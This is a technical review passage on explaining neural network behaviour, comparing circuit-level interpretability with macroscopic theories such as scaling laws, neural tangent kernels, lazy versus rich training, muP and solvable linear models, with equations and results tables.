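# Macroscopic statistical and circuit-level explanations of neural network behaviour

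## The two kinds of explanation and the terms they use

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers can inspect every one of these numbers, but they can't simply read off from them why the trained network behaves as it does. Two research traditions address this problem. One looks for regularities in aggregate quantities such as average error or speed of learning. The other tries to work out what the parts of a particular trained network compute.

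*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a small image classifier of the Inception design, trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. The network has 1,649,402 adjustable numbers. After training, it correctly classifies every training photograph and about 86 per cent of the test photographs. One can ask how its error would fall with ten times as many training photographs, why it does so well on new photographs when it has far more adjustable numbers than training examples, or by what steps it classified a particular photograph as a ship. The first question can be answered without mentioning any particular part of the network, but the third is hard to answer that way. Researchers in both the statistical and circuit-level traditions have tried to answer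 the second.

### The parts of a network and of its training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes a neuron as a simple function that takes a weighted sum of incoming signals and compares it with a threshold. The multipliers in the sum are the weights. The weights and thresholds together make up the network's parameters, usually written θ, so the whole network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The two traditions measure both weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and activations, which change with every input.

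Neurons side by side form a layer, and a deep network has several layers in sequence. The activations of one layer, written as a list, are a point in that layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which also has attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position and brings information from there to the current one. The ordinary neurons work on one position at a time, so only the heads relate one word to another.

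Training starts from random parameters. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent then finds the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, and the procedure is then called stochastic gradient descent.

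A network generalises when it does well on examples outside its training set. Zhang and colleagues define generalisation error as the difference between training error and test error. By that definition, a network that guesses at random on both sets has almost no generalisation error, so the measure is of little use without the training error.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, and knows the exact rule that updates the weights because it is written in the training code. They argue that networks are still hard to explain because architecture, data, objective and learning rule interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

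### Macroscopic accounts and circuit accounts

A macroscopic account explains a network's behaviour in terms of aggregate quantities over many weights, neurons or examples, without tracking individual parts. The best-known example is the scaling law, a power-law relation between loss and model size, data or compute. For the amount of data D it has, in its simplest form, the shape

L(D) ∝ D^(−α)

which is a straight line of slope −α on logarithmic axes. Simon and colleagues report that within a family of architectures the final test loss follows such laws in all three variables. The formula contains no cats, no ships and no neurons. Some macroscopic accounts are measured regularities of this kind, and others are calculations that start from the training equation and solve it in simplified cases. Simon and colleagues want to join the two into a quantitative theory of training, for which they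 propose the name learning mechanics.

A circuit account identifies the internal parts of a particular trained network, how they connect and what each computes. Its terms are "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curved edge. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use a much stricter definition, requiring a circuit to be the minimal subgraph responsible for a task. Simon and colleagues observe that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

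The example that set the pattern comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier related to the one above, Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to curves in one orientation. These neurons get much of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights linking a crude detector to a full one form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors share an orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. On this reading, the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. To check this, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to the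 algorithm they had inferred, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

Some neurons respond to several things with no evident common theme. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

The two kinds of explanation are usually compared to two ways of describing a gas in a box. A physicist can predict the gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount without tracking individual molecules. Roberts and Yaida recall that engineers and physicists first drew the laws of thermodynamics from careful observation of machines such as the steam engine, and that Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs showed only much later how these laws arise statistically from the motion of molecules. For neural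 networks, the microscopic description came first, since it is just the program, but Roberts and Yaida think the large-scale regularities are still missing.

The analogy with a gas is limited because the parts of a trained network, unlike gas molecules, are not interchangeable. Giving one neuron the incoming weights of another, while leaving its outgoing weights alone, will in general change the output. Roberts and Yaida acknowledge that training tunes the components very finely and that the neurons perform different tasks, so a small set of mathematical principles seems at first like a hopeless tool. They reply that systems with very many constituents tend to become simpler in the aggregate. This is a good reason to look for simple laws, but it doesn't establish in advance which behaviours will obey them. If a behaviour depends on a few specialised parts, averaging over all the parts may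 discard what needs to be explained.

### Where the two traditions come from

The macroscopic tradition comes from the statistical physics of magnets, particularly spin glasses, materials in which the interactions between atomic magnets (spins) are random and conflicting. In *Learning About Learning*, Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026) remark that the physicists who studied these materials cared about how many frozen arrangements a spin glass has, not which ones. In 1982, John Hopfield instead asked how to choose the interactions so that particular arrangements, representing memories, become the stable ones.

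In his model each of N neurons has a state σᵢ of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). To store P patterns ξ¹ to ξᴾ, each a list of N such values, one sets the weight between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ

and the network then has an energy E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ, with the stored patterns as low points so long as there are not too many of them. Started from a damaged version of a pattern, the network runs downhill to the intact one. Caprioti and colleagues illustrate this with 100 neurons that store the letters H and X and recover whichever one the starting state resembles. To follow the recall they don't need 100 numbers. The overlap (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ σᵢ, which equals 1 when the state matches the pattern exactly, sums up the progress in one. Later work found a bound on how many patterns a network of N neurons can faithfully recall, as Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural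 networks*, recounts. That bound is an early macroscopic result: it constrains a whole class of networks and names no neuron in any of them.

In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner treated the weights as unknowns and studied how many patterns any choice of them could store. Other researchers studied learning with teacher-student models, in which a fixed "teacher" network labels the inputs and a "student" network trains on those labels. Because they know the teacher, theorists can calculate how the student's average error changes as the number of examples grows. Simon and colleagues count Hopfield's and Gardner's work among the precursors of their own programme, which also focuses on the typical case rather than the worst case.

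The circuit tradition is younger. Researchers had studied individual neurons in vision models for years before Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, set out a programme in 2020 in three claims they called speculative. The claims were that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The field is now called mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They divide its methods into those that only observe weights and activations and those that change something inside the network or in its input to see what happens.

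### Why capacity does not explain generalisation

Before either tradition took its present form, statistical learning theory provided the standard explanation of why a trained model works on new data. It ties generalisation to capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. If the class has small enough capacity for the number of examples, then with high probability every model in it has a training error close to its true error. A low training error then reliably indicates a low true error, whichever model the training procedure selects.

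Zhang and colleagues tested whether this could be the reason in deep networks. They replaced the training labels of standard image classifiers with random ones and retrained the networks with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. A photograph of a cat was now as likely to be labelled "ship" as "cat", so there was no pattern to learn, but the networks still fitted the labels.

| Network on CIFAR10, no explicit regularisation | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
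|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, a test accuracy near 10 per cent is what guessing would give. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million random labels without any retuning of its settings. Networks also fitted images made of random noise.

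The capacity explanation still fails if capacity is limited to the functions gradient descent can reach in practice (the effective capacity), rather than all those the architecture could express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. If the reachable set were small and simple, training error and true error would have to stay close together on any data. True error is bound to be high on random labels, so training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

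Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate constraints on training such as a penalty on large weights, doesn't explain why networks generalise either. Inception scored 89.05 per cent on the test set with random image cropping and a weight penalty, and 85.75 per cent with neither, so it already generalised without them. The constraints also mostly failed to stop networks from fitting random labels, though AlexNet with a weight penalty was an exception.

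The result is consistent with statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that small capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but that a network may do well on some sources without such a guarantee. The two Inception runs had the same architecture, size, optimiser and settings, but only one generalised, so no property they share can fully explain why it did. The runs differed in their labels and in the weights that training produced from those labels.

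Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm itself may favour simple solutions, because in linear models stochastic gradient descent settles on a solution with small weights among the many that fit the data perfectly. Much later work has followed this suggestion. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that it confuses two meanings of "simplicity". The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to success on new data. Without such a link, "the network generalises because it found a simple solution" assumes much of what it is meant to explain. A macroscopic account can try to establish the link from the statistics of the data and the course of training, and a circuit account can try to establish it from what the final weights compute.

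### Four tests for an explanation

Results from the two traditions are awkward to compare because a statistical result is typically a curve, while a circuit-level result is typically a diagram of parts. Four questions apply to both.

One test of an account is whether it predicts a value before it is measured, since fitting a curve to losses already measured is easy. Scaling laws pass this test only in part. A law fitted to small networks can forecast the loss of a larger one, but according to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework robustly predicts the exponent α from the properties of the data and the architecture across realistic settings, so the exponent still has to be found by experiment.

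One test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effect of an intervention. Olah and colleagues apply this test to their own work, holding that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. Macroscopic explanations should likewise predict the effects of changing things such as the learning rate, the width of the layers or the amount of data. Success at predicting one kind of intervention is little evidence that an explanation can predict the other. For example, a scaling law doesn't predict what happens if someone deletes a particular neuron.

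Circuit-level and macroscopic explanations differ in how many networks they cover. A circuit explanation starts from a single network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four quite different designs, yet they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". Macroscopic laws usually cover more networks from the start, though their constants may hold only within one family of architectures. A law derived for a simplified model applies to real networks only to the extent that the simplifications don't make it inaccurate.

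Every explanation omits something, and Simon and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a map as detailed as the world would be useless. An omission becomes a problem when it bears on the question. For example, an average loss that falls smoothly doesn't show a sudden jump in performance on one kind of example. Circuit-level explanations can also be incomplete because the role of some weights is unknown. Olah and colleagues reported that they could not explain many of the smaller weights coming into the curve detectors, which were about as well understood as any neurons at the time.

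## Deriving training behaviour from solvable models and infinite-size limits

Theorists could in principle use the gradient descent rule to calculate what a network will learn and when, but nobody can solve the equations for a realistic network, because they couple every weight to every other. Theorists therefore solve them for simplified networks and check how much of the calculated behaviour appears in real ones.

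### A linear network that learns in steps

A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices, y = W₂W₁x. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, because W₂W₁ is itself a matrix. But it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this network's training equations exactly.

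Their solution splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix, and s is the mode's singular value. If the inputs name living things and the outputs list their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish.

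The solution needs several assumptions:

- The loss is squared error.
- The learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous in time, with a time constant τ equal to one divided by the learning rate.
- The inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated with one another and equal in variance.
- The starting weights line up with the modes of the task, so that no mode interferes with another.
- Within each mode, both layers start out equally strong.

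Each mode then has only two numbers to learn: a weight p from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and a weight q from the hidden layer to its output pattern. Gradient descent on the error (s − pq)² gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq)/τ and dq/dt = p(s − pq)/τ

so each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other. With p = q, the strength a = pq that the network has acquired in this mode obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

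Growth is slow while a is close to zero, fastest at a = s/2 and slow again near s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the starting strength. It reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If a task has one mode with s = 4 and another with s = 1, both starting at a₀ = 0.01, the strong mode reaches half strength at about 0.75τ and the weak one at about 2.30τ. By 1.12τ the strong mode is 95 per cent complete and the weak one about 9 per cent. The total error therefore drops steeply, nearly levels off and then falls again. A smaller starting value separates these drops more clearly. With a₀ at one millionth, the half-strength times are 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but each mode still takes exactly as long to rise from 5 to 95 per cent.

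Without the hidden layer, the steps disappear. The equation becomes da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and both modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ, whatever their s. In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to feedback between layers, in which a small weight in one layer slows learning in the other and a large weight speeds it up.

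Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula where its assumptions did not hold. They trained networks on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated by a random process running down a five-level binary tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights, with no special alignment, followed the calculated curves reasonably well, although competition between modes caused some delay. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity, also followed the curves reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this agreement was probably "problem dependent".

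The same analysis shows that a network whose hidden layer has room for only ten modes ends training with the ten strongest. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen this preference for strong modes, including small starting weights, extra depth and noise from small batches. The preference is an example, derived by calculation, of the bias towards simple solutions that Zhang and colleagues suspected. Such a bias would help if random errors in the labels mostly produce weak modes, because a network that has learned only the strong ones has picked up the signal and little of the noise, but it does harm if the signal itself is weak.

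### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A linear network can only learn linear functions of its input, so it does badly on tasks such as recognising photographs. The complementary simplification keeps the function nonlinear in the input x and makes it linear in the parameters θ:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output on x would change per small change in each parameter. Training this model is ordinary linear regression, with the entries of ∇f as fixed features. Its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel,

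K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how far a gradient step that corrects the output on x′ also moves the output on x. If K is large for two photographs of ships, correcting the network on one of them shifts its answer on the other as well.

For an ordinary network, the linear formula is accurate only near θ₀, and training can be expected to leave that neighbourhood quickly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that very wide networks stay within it. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights determine the kernel, regardless of the particular random weights drawn, and the kernel stays constant throughout training.

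Suppose a hidden layer has m neurons and the network scales each one's contribution to the output by 1/√m. The output then changes by about 1 if each neuron's activation shifts by about 1/√m in the right direction, because the scaled shifts add up to m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each activation shifts by only about 0.01. The weights hardly move, so the gradients hardly change, and the linear formula remains accurate throughout training.

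With a constant kernel and squared error, the training error can be written as a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input. Gradient descent shrinks each component of this sum independently. Component i decays as e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of its eigenfunction, so it halves in 0.69 units of time if the eigenvalue is 1 and in 6.9 units if it is 0.1.

This differs from the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues in two ways. All the errors start shrinking at once, without the long initial delay. The labels also don't affect the speeds, which the kernel and the inputs determine before training begins. In the linear network, the speeds depend on s, which comes from the correlation between inputs and labels.

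### Predicting test error from the kernel

When a network in this limit has finished training on squared error, its predictions are those of kernel regression, an older method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average test error of that method. They used the replica method from the physics of spin glasses, with the random choice of training set in the role of the frozen disorder. When the labels contain no noise, their formula amounts to

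E(P) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_ρ v_ρ (κ / (κ + Pη_ρ))²

where P is the number of training examples, η_ρ is the eigenvalue of eigenfunction ρ, and v_ρ is the share of the target function that lies along it. The numbers κ and γ follow from P, the eigenvalues and the amount of regularisation. Apart from the factor in front, an eigenfunction contributes its whole v_ρ to the error while Pη_ρ is far below κ, a quarter of it when the two are equal, and almost nothing once Pη_ρ is far above κ. As the data grow, kernel regression therefore picks up the eigenfunctions in order of eigenvalue.

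Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. One task was to tell 0s from 1s and the other to tell 8s from 9s. For both, the calculated error closely tracked the error measured over 50 trials, and it fell faster for 0s and 1s. The two tasks have very similar eigenvalues, so the difference comes from v_ρ. The distinction between 0 and 1 lies mostly along the top few eigenfunctions, while the distinction between 8 and 9 is spread over more of them. The formula also matched measurements with a different kernel on MNIST and CIFAR10. With noisy labels, it correctly predicted a range in which more data increases the test error.

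For kernel methods, this partly explains the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the eigenvalues, which depend only on the photographs, but it does change how the target's weight is distributed over the eigenfunctions. A sensible labelling can have much of its weight on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, while a random one spreads its weight over all of them, including those that would take far more examples to learn. The same method can therefore fit both sets of labels but generalise only from the sensible one.

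The result is less impressive as a prediction, though, than it looks from the curves. To find the v_ρ, Canatar and colleagues had to use the labels of the whole dataset, whereas someone forecasting performance on a new task would have only the training labels. The measured errors also come from kernel regression, so whether they resemble those of a network of ordinary size depends on how close that network stays to the linear formula.

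### Output scale separates lazy from rich training

Jacot and colleagues derived the constant kernel from infinite width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying a model's output by a large number α can also keep the kernel nearly constant. This works for almost any model, provided its output is set to start at zero. The larger α is, the less the weights have to move to produce a given output. Over a fixed training time, they move by an amount proportional to 1/α, and their distance from the weights of the model's linear approximation shrinks like 1/α². Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training. In the lazy regime, the internal representations barely change, and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method. In the rich regime, the representations change substantially to fit the task.

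Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a student network of 200 hidden neurons that learns from a teacher network with three. At α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and gather around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. At α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely move.

Chizat and colleagues then asked whether lazy training could explain the success of practical image classifiers. They trained widened versions of two standard designs on CIFAR10, once normally and once with α set to ten million.

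| Network on CIFAR10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did much worse than linear methods that had reached 84.2 and 82.3 per cent on the same test. Those methods used random or hand-designed features, so they also learned no representation.

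Part of the gap arises because optimisation failed. The lazy networks didn't fit their training data, since gradient descent makes very slow progress along some directions of the linearised problem. Chizat and colleagues mention another linearised network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4 per cent without data augmentation. The 28-point drop for VGG-11 therefore overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. Still, 77.4 per cent is well below 90, and it seems unlikely that practical image classifiers succeed through lazy training.

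A worse defect of the lazy limit, for anyone trying to connect the macroscopic and circuit traditions, is that training leaves the hidden activations on a given photograph unchanged, up to a vanishing correction. Nothing like the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues could therefore form unless the random starting weights already contained it. A theory of this limit can predict test error, but there are no learned features for it to explain.

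The theory of lazy training may still suit some stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) takes place in a nearly linear regime. Some theorists explain grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training set, as a late change from lazy to rich training.

### Infinite networks that learn features

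Features can change during training even at infinite width if each neuron's contribution is scaled by 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, instead of the 1/√m that freezes them. With the 1/m scale, tiny shifts no longer add up to a useful change in the output, so every neuron has to move substantially. At infinite width, the network's output starts at exactly zero because the random contributions cancel, and it grows as the neurons move.

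In the mean-field limit, theorists track the density of neurons over possible weight values rather than individual neurons, and training becomes a partial differential equation for that density. Simon and colleagues report that groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data. A mean-field description can therefore record which kinds of neuron exist and in what proportions, though it can't distinguish two neurons of the same kind. On a teacher-student task, Chizat and colleagues found that test error stayed close to zero at large widths with the mean-field scaling of 1/m, where m is the width, while networks with the 1/√m scaling generalised poorly as they grew.

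Roberts and Yaida, in their book based on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, restore feature learning differently. They keep the usual scaling and correct the infinite-width result for finite width n with a series in powers of 1/n, like the series physicists use for weakly interacting particles. In the leading term, the neurons behave independently and the representations stay fixed during training. The next term lets the kernel change, so features respond weakly to the data. These corrections accumulate from layer to layer, so their size depends on the ratio of depth to width, and the calculation works while this ratio is small. In a network about as deep as it is wide, the outcome varies so much between random initializations that the first few terms no longer suffice.

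A deep network has many scales to choose, because each layer has its own starting weight size and its own learning rate. One can write a learning rate as

η = η₀ × (width)^c

and ask which exponents c keep training stable, and still doing something, as the width grows. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked this out for a broad class of architectures. As Simon and colleagues summarise the answer, every workable choice leads either to frozen features or to features that evolve. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation, usually written μP, is the choice that makes features evolve.

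Since η₀ doesn't depend on the width, engineers can tune it on a small model, which takes less compute, and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate stayed nearly constant with μP, but fell as the width grew with the standard parameterisation, so a rate tuned on a narrow model was too high for a wide one. The transferred settings are close to optimal, though not exactly optimal, and only when both models are wide enough.

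This calculation has had the clearest effect on engineering of any in this section. Its prediction of what should happen when the width changes matches the experiment. But the theory behind it concerns the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain how well transfer works at ordinary widths, which are far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer depends on how quickly the best settings approach their limiting values as width grows, which the limit alone doesn't show. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that a small set of spectral statistics (summary numbers drawn from eigenvalues) converges quickly under μP and approximately determines the best settings.

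### The Discretization Hypothesis

All of this work on limits assumes that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, though theorists seldom say so. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving an equation for airflow on a computer by dividing space and time into a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. Width and depth would determine how fine the grid is, and the learning rate, batch size and dataset size might as well. On this view, finite size saves computation, memory and data but usually makes performance worse.

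Simon and colleagues also say their hypothesis would be disproved by a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way. The last condition makes the hypothesis much easier to defend. Finite networks often outperform their own lazy limit, but a defender can reply that the mean-field limit also learns features, at infinite width. Large learning rates, which correspond to a coarse grid in time, are another possible counterexample because they steer training towards flatter regions of the loss, which sometimes improves generalisation. In response, a defender can cite recent work on training with the full dataset at every step, in which a continuous process with an added curvature penalty closely follows the real trajectory. In both cases, the defender answers an apparent counterexample by choosing a better limit. A correct hypothesis may be refined this way, but this one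 is hard to test until someone specifies the limit beforehand.

Nobody knows yet which infinite-depth limit to use. In residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to a running total, theorists can scale the corrections by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. With 1/depth, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√depth it wanders as if pushed by random noise. Transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions.

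The order in which quantities become infinite can also matter. A network with infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so it can't reproduce how loss depends on model size in scaling laws. To capture that dependence, theorists have to let data and parameters grow together in a fixed ratio.

### What the solvable models leave out

Deep linear networks have nonlinear training dynamics but learn only linear functions, while kernel methods learn nonlinear functions but with fixed features. Real networks are nonlinear in both data and parameters, and features form through the interaction of these two nonlinearities. Simon and colleagues (2026) report that a few such cases have been solved but that no general framework exists.

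Theorists have relaxed some of the other assumptions. The solution of Saxe and colleagues needs starting weights that line up with the task. Newer exact solutions, which Nam and colleagues review, cover a wider range of starting weights, provided that

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix and λ measures how unequal the two layers are. With λ near zero, the network learns its strongest modes first, even from large starting weights. With λ far from zero, the heavier layer hardly moves, the lighter one does nearly all the learning, and training is almost lazy. So the balance between layers controls the regime as well as the output scale does. These solutions are still for linear networks, and only for ones with as many outputs as inputs.

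Nam and colleagues also compare their model with a nonlinear network. The task combines many small problems, each of which asks whether the number of 1s among a few particular input bits is odd or even, and some problems come up much more often than others. Their model gives each problem its own pair of weights, so it learns each one along an S-shaped curve like that of Saxe and colleagues. After they calibrated it on the first problem alone, the model tracked how a two-layer network with ReLU neurons, which output zero below their threshold, learned the others as training time, data or network size increased. But the model starts with a function that solves each problem, while the network has to discover it. The agreement is therefore evidence about the order and timing of learning, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the relevant bits.

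A ReLU neuron is linear on all the inputs that activate it, which gives theorists another way to extend their results beyond linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a theory of feature learning in ReLU networks out of linear modules, whose training it can calculate with the methods of Saxe and colleagues. Other recent work keeps the nonlinearity and simplifies the data. Theorists have exact results for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, and solvable models of attention. They have also proved that fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the inputs are random Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions. The networks can find those directions, while kernel methods have to treat all directions alike. Photographs and text aren't Gaussian, so it's unclear how much of this advantage carries over to them.

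Theorists disagree about what to do next. Nam and colleagues want new studies to focus first on the interaction between layers and leave nonlinear activations until the simpler models have reached their limits. They argue that a linear network already shows sudden jumps in performance, lazy and rich regimes, and something close to grokking, so none of these requires nonlinear neurons. That is a fair inference about what is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the same cause operates in a large language model, where sudden jumps could have several sources. Intervening on the nonlinear network gives better evidence than noting that it behaves like a linear one. If the interaction between layers is responsible, rescaling one layer at the start of training should change the full nonlinear network's behaviour in the direction the linear model predicts. Nam and colleagues point to such results,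 in which the initial imbalance between layers controls whether a nonlinear network trains lazily or richly and how long its generalisation is delayed.

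## Empirical laws of loss, curvature and final-layer geometry

The calculations described so far start from the training equation. Researchers have also worked in the other direction, by measuring an aggregate quantity over many training runs, finding a formula that fits it and then looking for a derivation. They have now derived some of these formulas fully and others only in part.

### Loss as a power of size and data

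A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only size or only data held a model back, its test loss followed

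L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076 or L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N_c and D_c are constants. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95, a fall of about 5 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

These formulas fall to zero as N or D grows, which can't be right, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

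L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The last two terms make up the reducible loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and got constants noticeably different from the published ones. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate.

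| Fit | Floor E | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Much of the gap between the exponents 0.076 and 0.35 comes from whether the formula includes a floor. With the refitted constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of about 1.97, of which its limited size accounts for only 0.08. Doubling the parameters cuts that 0.08 by 21 per cent, but the total loss by less than 1 per cent. A formula without a floor is fitted to the small change in the total, so its exponent is small. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted exponent for Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

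Engineers use these formulas to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on most tests. The largest models used in the fits had about 16 billion parameters, so the prediction was for a model larger than any of them.

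The two groups' disagreement also shows how much a fitted exponent depends on the procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it partly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run. But Barkeshli and colleagues kept the schedule the same and reproduced most of the disagreement in two-layer transformers by changing which parameters they counted. When they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Size and data grew at nearly the same rate when these parameters were included.

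Barkeshli and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind Chinchilla one model size at a time. The data exponent varied with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and the fits changed with the range of data included. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

### Predicting the exponent from the data

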